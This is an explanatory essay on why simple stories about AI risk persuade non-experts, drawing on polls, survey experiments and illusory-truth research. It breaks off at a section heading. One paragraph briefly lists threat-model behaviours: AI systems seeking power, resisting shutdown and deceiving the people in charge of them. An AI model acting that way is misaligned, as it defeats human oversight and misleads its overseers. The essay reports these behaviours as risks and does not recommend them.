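# Why Some Simple Stories About AI Risk Win Over Non-Experts

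## Simple stories about AI and what it means for them to spread

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or advanced systems acting against human wishes. Researchers argue about these dangers in long papers with many qualifications. Most other people learn about them from something shorter, such as a headline, a politician's remark or a film they once saw. A simple story is a short account of AI danger or safety with few causes, a clear actor and one outcome. Such a story may be false, but it can also be true, just as the simple claim "smoking causes cancer" is true.

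Psychologists have long studied whether people favour claims that are easy to take in, and political scientists and campaigners have recently begun testing messages about AI on the public. Both kinds of research are relevant to whether some stories about AI win over non-experts because they are simple or for other reasons, such as being frightening, having famous backers, or being right.

A non-expert is anyone who neither builds AI systems nor studies them or their dangers, and so cannot check claims about them from personal knowledge. This includes many well-informed people, such as a professor of climate science, and many legislators. A few legislators have technical training, but all of them must also vote on hospitals, taxes and defence, and they depend on staff, witnesses and lobbyists for information about most of these subjects. When AI experts disagree, a legislator usually has to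 decide whom to trust because they cannot realistically work through the technical argument.

### The main stories

Seven stories come up again and again:

- Extinction: advanced AI could escape human control and end or disempower humanity.
- Job loss: AI will do people's work more cheaply and leave many of them without any.
- Harm to children: chatbots damage young people, in the worst cases by drawing them towards suicide.
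- Misuse for weapons: someone will use AI to build a terrible weapon, such as an engineered virus.
- Race with China: if the United States slows down, China will take the lead.
- Cures and abundance: AI will defeat diseases and make everyone richer.
- Hype: the danger is exaggerated, often by people who profit from the attention.

Stories about job loss and harm to children are present-harm stories when they describe damage that AI already does. Stories about China, cures and hype usually serve as reassurance stories, which give the listener a reason to think the danger is unreal, manageable or worth accepting. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think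 artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. These two reassurance stories are in tension, because the race with China could be a reason to press on even if the danger is real, but a hoax would leave no danger to weigh against the race.

Ordinary people combine stories too, so one story can gain believers without another losing them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 US adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and that AI can lead to medical breakthroughs.

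These seven stories are a selection. When the organisation Clearer Thinking studied common worries about AI in October 2025, it used a list of sixteen, the last of which was that AI systems might suffer. Even that list did not include the effect of data centres on their neighbours, a worry that became more prominent while the study was running.

### An argument in 22 words

The best-known short version of an AI argument is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It says, in paraphrase, that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI drives humanity extinct, as it does with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI,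 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports more than 350 signatories.

Someone who knows only the sentence does not know how AI would cause extinction. The Center for AI Safety explains this in a longer text on its website. AI systems might pursue badly specified goals, drift away from their original goals, seek power, resist shutdown and deceive the people in charge of them. Companies might put profit before safety and cause an accident, or let thieves steal a dangerous model. The Center's summary of the same work adds that people might deliberately use AI to engineer pandemics. The 22-word sentence covers all of these events without distinguishing between them, although they are quite different and have different remedies.

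The statement also gives no probability, date or remedy. It doesn't mention the harms that AI already does, although Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, mentions malicious use and misinformation in the press release. A short preamble supplied some context, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

Hendrycks cut all this deliberately. He told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do, and that a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message". Each extra clause would have given some signatory a reason to refuse. According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, which a list of names under a single sentence does better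 than an argument.

The sentence also lacks an actor. It mentions nobody who builds the AI and gives nobody in particular the duty to make it safe, so by the definition above it is only part of a story, and readers have to supply the rest. Some draw on films. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Boston 25 News in October 2026, brought up *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and added, "People relate to that." Others supply a motive for the warning, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) did when it asked, the day the statement came out, whether it was a marketing ploy. This is the hype story with the signatories as its villains.

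### Easy to tell and dangerous are different things

Some scholars had worried about stories of this kind well before 2023. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics, held in the summer of 2020, about the stories people commonly tell about AI and the ones they leave untold. One participant, from the arts and humanities, brought up the books of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who write about AI that would far exceed human abilities. This participant said their thought experiments are so vivid that they make the subject very easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Another observed that AI is often used in factories, farms and postal processing, which make for "boring stories" that the interviewees thought hardly anyone tells.

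The interviews have limits as evidence. Chubb and colleagues make clear that they studied what experts believed about the dominant stories and did not measure the stories themselves. They also assumed in their questions that dominant stories existed. The interviews are also old. Almost all the participants regarded AI beyond human level as fiction, and one, a scientist, called the threats to jobs and to humanity "absolute nonsense" because AI systems could do only narrow tasks. That was a simple story too, and it has held up poorly. By October 2026, Boston 25 News was reporting that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown.

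The participant's point about vividness still holds, because it is a point of logic. How easily a risk turns into a story depends on its characters and its ending, not on the facts that determine how large the risk is. The ease of telling a story is therefore no evidence that the danger it describes is either great or trivial.

### Three kinds of simplicity

"Simple" can mean that a story uses easy words, that it has few causes, or that people have heard it before. Easy words add to what psychologists call processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to read, understand or call to mind. Structural simplicity depends on how many causes and steps an explanation has. Familiarity is the sense of having met a statement or idea before, even if one doesn't remember where. The three overlap, since a familiar statement also tends to feel easy, and people can mistake that feeling for a sign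 of truth. However, a story can have one of these qualities without the others.

The 2023 statement uses bureaucratic words like "mitigating" and "societal-scale," which make it a little harder to read, but its structure is very simple because it describes no mechanism. It also places AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which were already familiar to most people in 2023.

The argument for racing China, by contrast, is easy to state but takes several steps of reasoning. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who dislikes the argument, summed it up for Boston 25 News as "they're doing it, so we have to do it". It assumes that China would not slow down if the United States did, that falling behind would do serious harm, and that this harm would outweigh any loss of safety from moving fast. The Center's claim that "AIs could optimize flawed objectives" involves only a single cause,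 but its wording would lose most readers.

A campaigner testing messages might rewrite a warning in shorter words, drop two of the causes it gives and add a reference to a well-known film. If the new version does better, nobody can tell which change helped.

### Noticed, believed, repeated, ranked, acted on

A story can "win" in any of five senses. People may notice it briefly, believe it is true or likely, or repeat it, sometimes only to mock it. They may also rank it high among the problems they care about, which political scientists call salience, or act on it by signing a petition, changing a vote or drafting a law. The extinction story has done well on some of these measures and poorly on others.

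*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) judged the 2023 statement the most successful effort to date at capturing public and media attention for AI risk. It also found that public searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low throughout, so most of the attention may have come from the media. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and they chose their evidence with that case in mind. At 22 words, the statement was short enough for Roose, DW and the Los Angeles Times to print in full, which they could not have done with a research paper.

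Belief is harder to measure. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It also estimated that 68% worried about AI in daily life only a little, or not at all. Half the public would put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. People can evidently agree that a risk deserves priority while thinking it remote. They can also reject the statement without denying the danger. When Rethink Priorities looked into why people disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while many others argued that different threats were more imminent.

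By September 2026, belief looked stronger. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Politico in which 17% of US adults thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The question differs from the one asked in 2023, so the two polls do not show a trend. Wording matters a good deal. The Pulse of NH describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from about the same time in which 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction.

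The story has done badly on salience. In June 2025, a survey of some 10,000 people in five countries by Trippenbach and colleagues found that AI ranked well down the list of problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Just before the November 2026 US midterms, after a year of alarming news, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) still reported the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top.

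The evidence of action is mixed. In the Politico survey, 48% favoured a pause in AI development, but saying so to a pollster takes no effort. The Blaze also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, which Trump rejected. Proposing a bill is clearly an action, but a single senator can do it even when most voters are thinking about prices.

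People are more likely to expect job losses across the country than to fear for their own jobs. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete.

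### How researchers test whether a story works

Polls record what people think but seldom why, so researchers run experiments to learn whether a story changed anyone's mind. For example, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online studies with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms, and others about its benefits.

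A survey experiment is a survey that uses random assignment, which means that chance decides who reads what. If people chose their own headlines, anxious people might pick the frightening ones, and their answers would differ for reasons unrelated to what they read. When thousands of people are assigned at random, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a later difference between them most likely comes from the text.

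A control group doesn't receive the treatment and serves as the baseline. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, this group saw no headlines. Comparisons with it therefore mix the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading anything about AI.

Preregistration is a public, dated record of what researchers expect to find and how they will test it, filed before they see the results. It guards against the common temptation to publish only the tests that appear to succeed. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, and each test had a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, about three or four would still appear to succeed. Running so many tests also calls for stronger evidence from each, and some of Hoes and Gilardi's weaker results faded once they adjusted for this.

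An effect size is the amount of difference that the treatment makes. Extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. An average rise of 0.28 is what one would see if 28 readers in every 100 moved up one step and the other 72 stayed where they were. Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average:

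$$d = \frac{\text{treatment average} - \text{control average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A similar measure, $g$, includes a slight correction for small samples. If we assume, for illustration, that the standard deviation was one point, the first study's effect would be $d = 0.28$. If the ratings also followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the extinction headlines would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the headlines had no effect. The effect would be real, but the two groups' ratings would still be much alike.

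Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all their headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups only in content. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means their results cannot show whether easier wording would have persuaded more people.

Comparisons over time are even weaker evidence. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how worried they were in April and June 2023, before and after the Center's statement. A random June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random April one. Even if that small difference is real, the statement may not have caused it, because there was no control group and AI was in the news all spring.

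## Why easy and familiar statements feel true

By June 2023, an American who followed the news had probably heard several times that AI could end humanity. Psychologists would expect this repetition to make the claim more believable, even without new arguments, which they call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure statements, often while rating something irrelevant, such as how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first list with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer.

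Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* and found a small but robust effect. Psychologists still disagree about why it happens, and their explanations lead to different expectations about how people will respond to a newly worded warning about AI, a reassurance from a speaker nobody trusts, or a danger they have heard about for years.

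### How ease becomes a sign of truth

The most common explanation, the fluency account, is that readers take the ease of understanding a statement as a sign that it is true. Reading a statement once makes it quicker to read and understand the next time, and clear print or a rhyme can have a similar effect on first reading. On this account, readers notice the ease but not its cause.

People can mistake the ease of understanding a claim for a sign that it is true. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. Ease sometimes does reflect the quality of a claim, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But a claim can also be easy to understand because the reader has seen it before, and that ease feels much the same.

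The usual explanation for why ease suggests truth, set out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people have learned from experience that the two tend to go together. Ease may also feel pleasant. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded 75 participants' facial muscle activity and found that repeated statements drew small emotional reactions, which predicted whether the participants would judge the statements true.

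Even on this account, ease is probably not the only reason a familiar claim feels true. A reader may also consciously remember seeing the claim and treat that memory as confirmation. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, separate this recollection, which people can control, from the automatic gain in ease.

Some kinds of ease affect judgements of truth more than others. Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing a statement, and conceptual fluency is the ease of understanding it. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) compared the two by first showing people trivia such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag". Participants then saw statements that either repeated this content in different words or were new, with varying contrast between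 the letters and the background. Some judged whether the statements were true, and others judged how attractive they looked. Repeating the content had the stronger effect on judgements of truth, while visual contrast had the stronger effect on judgements of beauty.

If that result carries over to AI, whether readers believe a leaflet should depend more on whether they have come across its idea before than on how it looks. Every newspaper that printed the Center for AI Safety's statement made the statement's central idea a little easier for readers to grasp the next time they saw it.

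### Discounting ease, and learning to distrust it

People don't always mistake ease for truth. *The Trajectory of Truth* notes that when the source of the ease is obvious, they may correctly attribute it to repetition. For example, someone who has watched the same advertisement three times in an hour knows why the slogan sounds familiar and can discount the feeling.

Telling people about the effect can prompt this kind of discounting. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) explained the effect to participants and asked them to prevent it, and found that it shrank. A vaguer warning seems to do less. Across the studies Ye and colleagues pooled, telling participants that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Most people get neither warning outside a laboratory, and Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite evidence that people underestimate how much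 repetition sways them.

In *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, however, Schmidt (2025) argues that discounting makes the fluency account very hard to refute. He gave participants statements with simpler or more complex syntax. The simpler ones should have been easier to process and therefore have seemed truer. In his first two experiments, repetition made statements seem truer, as usual, but simpler syntax did not. A defender of the fluency account could reply that participants noticed the easy syntax and discounted it. Schmidt objects that the account could then explain either result, by ease if simple sentences seem truer and by discounting if they don't. The reply would be more convincing if researchers had separate evidence that participants had noticed what made the sentences easy.

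The evidence that repetition makes statements seem true is much firmer than the evidence that every kind of ease does. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the results of other ways of raising fluency, such as visual contrast, as mixed. This makes it harder to explain the success of simple stories by fluency alone.

People can also learn to treat ease as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements where the easy ones tended to be false and the difficult ones true. Afterwards they judged easy statements less likely to be true. In another experiment, ease came from colour contrast during training and from repetition during the test. The reversal carried over, and familiar statements seemed less likely to be true than new ones.

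Learning to distrust slick presentation may not make people distrust familiar statements. Vogel and colleagues describe a later experiment by Silva and others, who used similar training but varied contrast and repetition together in the test. Participants distrusted high-contrast statements but still trusted repeated ones.

The effect of repetition also depends on the question people have in mind. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information*, found that repetition can strengthen the impression that a statement circulates as fake news on social media, whether or not it is true. When they asked whether statements were false, without mentioning fake news or social media, repetition made the statements seem less false. A person who has often heard that AI could kill everyone may therefore be more likely to believe it, but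 also more likely to see it as the sort of thing people hype if somebody raises the subject of hype.

### A network of linked ideas

Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed a different explanation in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*. They assume that memory is a network of concepts. The words of a statement call up things the reader already knows about, which the theory calls references. A statement seems true when it has many references and they fit together. Reading "AI could cause a catastrophe like a pandemic" links AI to pandemics, at least faintly, and the link is already there on the next reading. The statement may also be easier to process by then, but on this account it seems true because of the coherent links, which also produce the ease.

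Paraphrases are a poor test between the fluency and referential accounts, because both can predict that a paraphrase will seem truer. If the effect depended only on perceptual fluency, changing the words should remove most of it. But conceptual fluency would survive the change, because the meaning is the same. The referential account also predicts that a paraphrase will seem truer, provided that it joins the same concepts in the same way. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between repeating a statement word for word and repeating its gist, which counts against a purely perceptual explanation but is consistent with the other two. However, only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from gist repetition.

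The simple fluency account and the referential account predict different responses to contradictions. Suppose someone reads that a river flows north, and later judges the statement that it flows south. The river and the idea of flowing are both fresh in mind, so the new statement should be easy to process, and on the fluency account it should seem more credible. On the referential account it should seem less credible, because it clashes with a link the reader has just formed. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, point out that Unkelbach and Rom had already found the second pattern. Participants responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to wholly new statements but rated the contradictions as less true, which ease of processing alone cannot explain.

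Unkelbach and Rom had not warned their participants, however, that the original statements might be false. People might reasonably have assumed they were being given facts, and simply learned and applied them. Mikell and Powell therefore ran three preregistered experiments, with 1,020 participants, and made clear that the statements could be true or false. They also used less direct implications. For example, they paired the false statement that no US astronaut had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986 with the true statement that the space shuttle *Columbia* disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To notice the contradiction, a reader has to infer that *Columbia* had a crew and that the crew died. Across the experiments, mere exposure to such premises still shifted participants' ratings of statements that followed from or contradicted them.

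Mikell and Powell take this as evidence that exposure changes what people believe, and doesn't only make a sentence feel familiar. The difference matters in practice because familiarity helps a claim only when people encounter it, or something much like it, again, while a belief can also affect their conclusions about matters the original claim didn't cover.

These chains of thought need not be sound. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) tested relations that carry over from one pair to the next, such as "taller than", and relations that do not, such as "is a friend of". In both cases, statements seemed truer when participants could infer them from earlier ones.

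None of these experiments concerned AI, but the referential account may explain why people believe some AI stories more readily. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator*, had machines, rebellion and mass death linked in memory before he read any warning about real systems. By the same reasoning, someone who has often heard that AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products may doubt a sincere warning the first time they hear it. Familiarity with one story can then make another less believable, which we would not expect from ease alone.

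### Inside a single judgement

A person judging a trivia statement usually answers within a few seconds, and the time taken contains information that the answer does not. Psychologists use diffusion models to extract it. These models treat a choice between "true" and "false" as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, which continues until the total reaches one of two limits. If the lower limit, at 0, stands for "false" and the upper limit, at $a$, stands for "true", the running total $X$ changes according to

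$$dX = v\,dt + dW$$

where $W$ is random noise and $v$ is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of "true". The total starts at some point $z$ between the limits. A starting point closer to $a$ is a response bias, a lean towards "true" before the person has weighed anything. The model also includes nondecision time, which covers everything other than deciding, such as reading the words and pressing the key.

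The probability of answering "true" is

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2vz}}{1-e^{-2va}}$$

or simply $z/a$ when the drift is zero. For an illustration, put the upper limit at 2. A person who starts halfway, at 1, with no drift, answers "true" half the time. Moving the starting point to 1.2 raises this to 60%. Leaving the start at 1 and setting the drift to 0.2 also raises it to about 60%. The answers alone therefore cannot distinguish a lean towards "true" from quicker evidence for it. The response times can, because a head start makes "true" answers faster than "false" ones, while in this simple model drift from the halfway point leaves them equally fast on average.

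Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, fitted a model of this kind to the judgements of 75 people, who saw new and repeated statements after ten minutes and again after a week. Repetition shortened nondecision time, moved the starting point towards "true" and raised the drift rate. All three effects were weaker after a week.

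In a second experiment, 81 participants read a question, sometimes one they had seen before, and then judged a one-word answer to it, so the researchers could time the reading separately. People read repeated questions faster, and the bias towards "true" remained when they judged the answer. The effect on drift disappeared, but returned when the researchers added reading time to response time. They suggest that people start gathering evidence while reading the question. That may be right, but adding reading time could also make faster reading look like faster gathering of evidence. The drift result seems the least secure of the three.

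The bias is the most interesting part for anyone studying persuasion, because it means people lean toward an answer before they start weighing the statement. Schmidt, however, used a different family of models and found more support for the counterintuitive idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. He thinks a response bias may still be the right description under some conditions. With samples as small as Stump's, I would not treat the question as settled.

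### When trusting repetition makes sense

Trusting what one hears repeatedly may be sensible. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who are trying to be accurate will tend to agree on the right answer but make different mistakes. *That's just like, your opinion, man* explains that the right answer is therefore likely to come up more often than any one of the wrong ones.

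An invented example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that a person meets a true claim again with probability 0.4 and a false one with probability 0.2. The probability that a claim is true, given that the person has met it before, is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Out of 1,000 claims, the person will have met 200 true ones and 100 false ones. A claim the person has not met before is true with probability 3/7, or about 43%. Familiarity is therefore evidence of truth in this world, and the person is right to believe familiar claims more than new ones.

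Suppose a campaign repeats false claims until people meet them with probability 0.4, the same as true ones. A person will then have met 200 true claims and 200 false ones, so a familiar claim is true only half the time and familiarity no longer helps separate true from false. Someone who keeps the old habit will still put the chance at 2/3. They will also trust new claims too little, putting them at 43% when half of those are now true as well. A campaign for true claims would have the opposite effect. If people met true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones still with 0.2, a familiar claim would be true four times in five, and the habit would make people too cautious about it.

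Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, built a more general model on this principle. In their model, it is rational to believe repeated statements more when their source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. This increase in belief should shrink or reverse when most of the source's statements are false. They tested this by randomly assigning 4,966 people to one of two sets of 16 news headlines, one with 12 true headlines and the other with 12 false ones. Participants went through their set three times, saying whether they would like, comment on or share each headline, and later rated their belief in a mix of old and new headlines on a 100-point scale.

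Repetition had an overall effect of 2.0 points, with a gap of 1.5 points between the two groups. According to the preprint of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people in the mostly false group showed no illusory truth effect, and some believed headlines less after seeing them repeated. In a further experiment with 2,484 people, Orchinik and colleagues used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants' trust in the speaker best predicted how much repetition swayed them.

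The pooled evidence gives less support to the idea that people adjust to how reliable a source is. Ye and colleagues found that the share of true statements in an experiment made no difference to the size of the effect. But they compared studies that differed in many other ways, and participants judging obscure trivia may have had no idea how many of the statements were false. Orchinik and colleagues assigned the quality of the source at random and used headlines that people had some chance of recognising as false, so their result is better evidence that people can adjust. They acknowledge, though, that repetition in a laboratory may differ from repetition in ordinary life.

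The rational account is compatible with the fluency account, since people could use ease to keep track of what they have met before. But the rational account suggests that AI is a difficult case. People can learn which sources to trust about the weather because they find out whether it rained. They cannot check whether advanced AI will escape human control, or whether slowing down would let China take the lead, until it is too late for the answer to help. Campaigners and politicians also repeat their preferred stories on purpose, so how often a person has heard a story may reflect its promoters' persistence more than its truth.

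### Believing in a danger and feeling it

Repetition should make the statement "AI is dangerous" more believable, but older research seems to point the other way. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and cars on a range of qualities. People saw the hazards they dreaded as the riskiest, and hazards that seemed new and poorly understood also tended to worry them more than familiar ones. Most people, for example, drive to work without much fear even though they know that people die in car crashes.

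The two findings involve different kinds of familiarity, one with statements about a hazard and the other with the hazard itself. A person can have either without the other, for example by reading daily warnings about AI but never using a chatbot, or by using a chatbot all day and ignoring the news. The findings also involve different outcomes, because people can agree that something is dangerous without being afraid of it. The June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll fits this distinction, since it found broad agreement but little daily worry.

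These distinctions don't fully resolve the conflict, because repeating a warning may eventually reduce the fear it causes. Lu, Xie and Liu (2015), in *Inverted U-shaped model*, ran an experiment on reports of a food risk and found that perceived risk rose over the first few repetitions and then fell. Mahida, Shoaib and Obrecht (2017), in *Risk Salience Moderates the Relationship Between over Repetition of Risky Information*, a conference poster with preliminary results, saw a similar trend and suggested that the information loses its emotional force.

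Research on wrongdoing shows more clearly that repetition can make people believe a claim more while reacting to it less strongly. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, texted people headlines about corporate misconduct. Repeated headlines seemed truer, but the acts they described seemed less unethical. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, had already found that repetition softens moral judgement. Judging whether an act is wrong differs from judging a risk, but many stories about AI's present harms describe corporate wrongdoing. Readers might doubt a tenth report of a chatbot harming a child less than the first, and also feel less outrage.

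An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly varying how many times people read the same warning about AI, from once to perhaps twenty times, and then asking them whether it is true and how worried they feel. If worry follows belief, the two should rise and level off together. If repetition dulls the emotion, belief should hold steady after many readings while worry falls. If both fall, people have probably begun to distrust the warning, perhaps because they have noticed that someone keeps pushing it.

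A second group could read warnings that each describe a new incident. If repetition dulls emotion, new incidents should keep people worried, but they should do little for people who have come to see the whole subject as propaganda. To test the effect of familiarity with the hazard itself, researchers could have some people use an AI system every day for a month without seeing any warnings. Slovic's work suggests that their worry would fall even if they still agreed that AI could be dangerous.

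Repeating "AI is safe" should make the statement more believable, and growing used to AI should make it less frightening. Both effects favor reassurance, so reassuring stories would be a less sharp test than warnings, where only the first effect helps the message. This difference may give reassurance an advantage during a long campaign, regardless of which side is right.

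## Laboratory experiments on repeated claims

If repetition favours reassurance during a long campaign, the size of the advantage depends on how much each repetition adds to belief. Psychologists have measured this since 1977, nearly always with the design described earlier. People read some statements and then, either immediately or up to several months later, rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. The effect of repetition is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones.

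Researchers usually choose statements that hardly anyone can confidently call true or false. For *The Trajectory of Truth*, a separate group of people rated 240 trivia statements, and the researchers kept the 128 closest to the middle of the scale. They also rotated the lists, so that a statement one participant had already seen was new to another. Otherwise, the repeated statements might seem truer only because they happened to be more plausible.

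### The average effect

The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repetition raised truth ratings by $g = 0.37$, a little over a third of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Ye and colleagues excluded experiments that showed a statement more than once before the test, so the estimate reflects a single earlier exposure.

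To put this in more familiar terms, suppose that ratings of old and new claims both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that someone draws one rating at random from each. The chance that the old claim has the higher rating is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(0.26)\approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. So the repeated claim comes out ahead about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. Even this may be slightly generous for a single claim. Studies often average each participant's ratings over a batch of statements before they measure the spread, and averages vary less than single ratings do.

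The figure of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. Small studies give erratic results, so their estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect. In this literature the scatter is lopsided, and small studies with weak or negative results are scarce, probably because some of them never reached publication. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a line of the form

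$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,SE_i^2 + \text{error}$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error of each estimate, a measure of its imprecision. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the effect one would expect from a perfectly precise study. This method becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as they do here.

Missing data are a further problem. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because too many papers left out the necessary figures, as they explain in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. A 2010 meta-analysis filled in missing standard deviations for 23 of its 51 studies with values borrowed from the others. If the studies that report standard deviations are also the more careful ones, the borrowed values will be too small and the effects will look too large. Ye and colleagues filled in standard deviations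 for 136 of their 366 effect sizes. When they repeated the analysis with the lowest and highest values found in other studies, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. This makes it unlikely that the borrowed values account for the whole effect, though it doesn't fully answer the objection.

Ye and colleagues also had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not preregistered their plans. The effects in these studies did not differ reliably from those in the other 43.

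The effects also vary widely around this average. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average itself. If those effects followed a bell curve, about one in five would be below zero, meaning that repetition made statements seem less true. Of the 99 articles, 49 report work in Europe and 47 in North America, but only one in Asia and one in South America, so the pooled figure is weak evidence of how people in China or India would respond.

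### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The table shows how the average effect differed between types of experiment. These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| Feature | Version | Average effect ($g$) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Standard statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
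| Task at first reading | Reading or listening only | 0.47 | 73 |
| | Unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| | Judging truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| Cue at first reading | Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| | No cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| | Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Delay before the test | None | 0.46 | 135 |
| | Up to a day | 0.33 | 138 |
| | Two days to a week | 0.36 | 47 |
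| | More than a week | 0.25 | 41 |

The low figure for headlines is the most relevant to AI, because many people encounter stories about AI through headlines. By the same calculation, an effect of 0.17 gives a repeated headline about a 55% chance of outscoring a new one. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers who use headlines are less careful to choose ambiguous ones, and that the look of a social media post may put readers on guard. They also cite evidence that repetition does not reliably help headlines phrased as questions. The Los Angeles Times asked whether the 2023 extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and repeating that question may help the hype story less than repeating an assertion would.

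Cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect of repetition on average. A general warning at the start that some statements might be false did not reliably reduce it; the effect averaged 0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without one. Among the cues about particular statements, corrective feedback, signs that the source was unreliable and phrases like "it is unlikely that" all reduced the effect. Simple labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect, although this estimate rests on only five effect sizes. Telling voters that there is a lot of hype about AI is a general warning, and on this evidence it would do little to weaken any particular claim.

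Repetition's effect on how true a statement seemed did not differ reliably between true and false statements. It also did not differ reliably with the time people had to judge each statement. The effect size was 0.42 when they had five seconds or less and 0.37 when they went at their own pace.

These comparisons are all between studies that differed in several ways at once, and the features Ye and colleagues examined explain only about 37% of the variation between studies. Experiments that vary one feature at a time are better evidence.

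### More repetitions and longer delays

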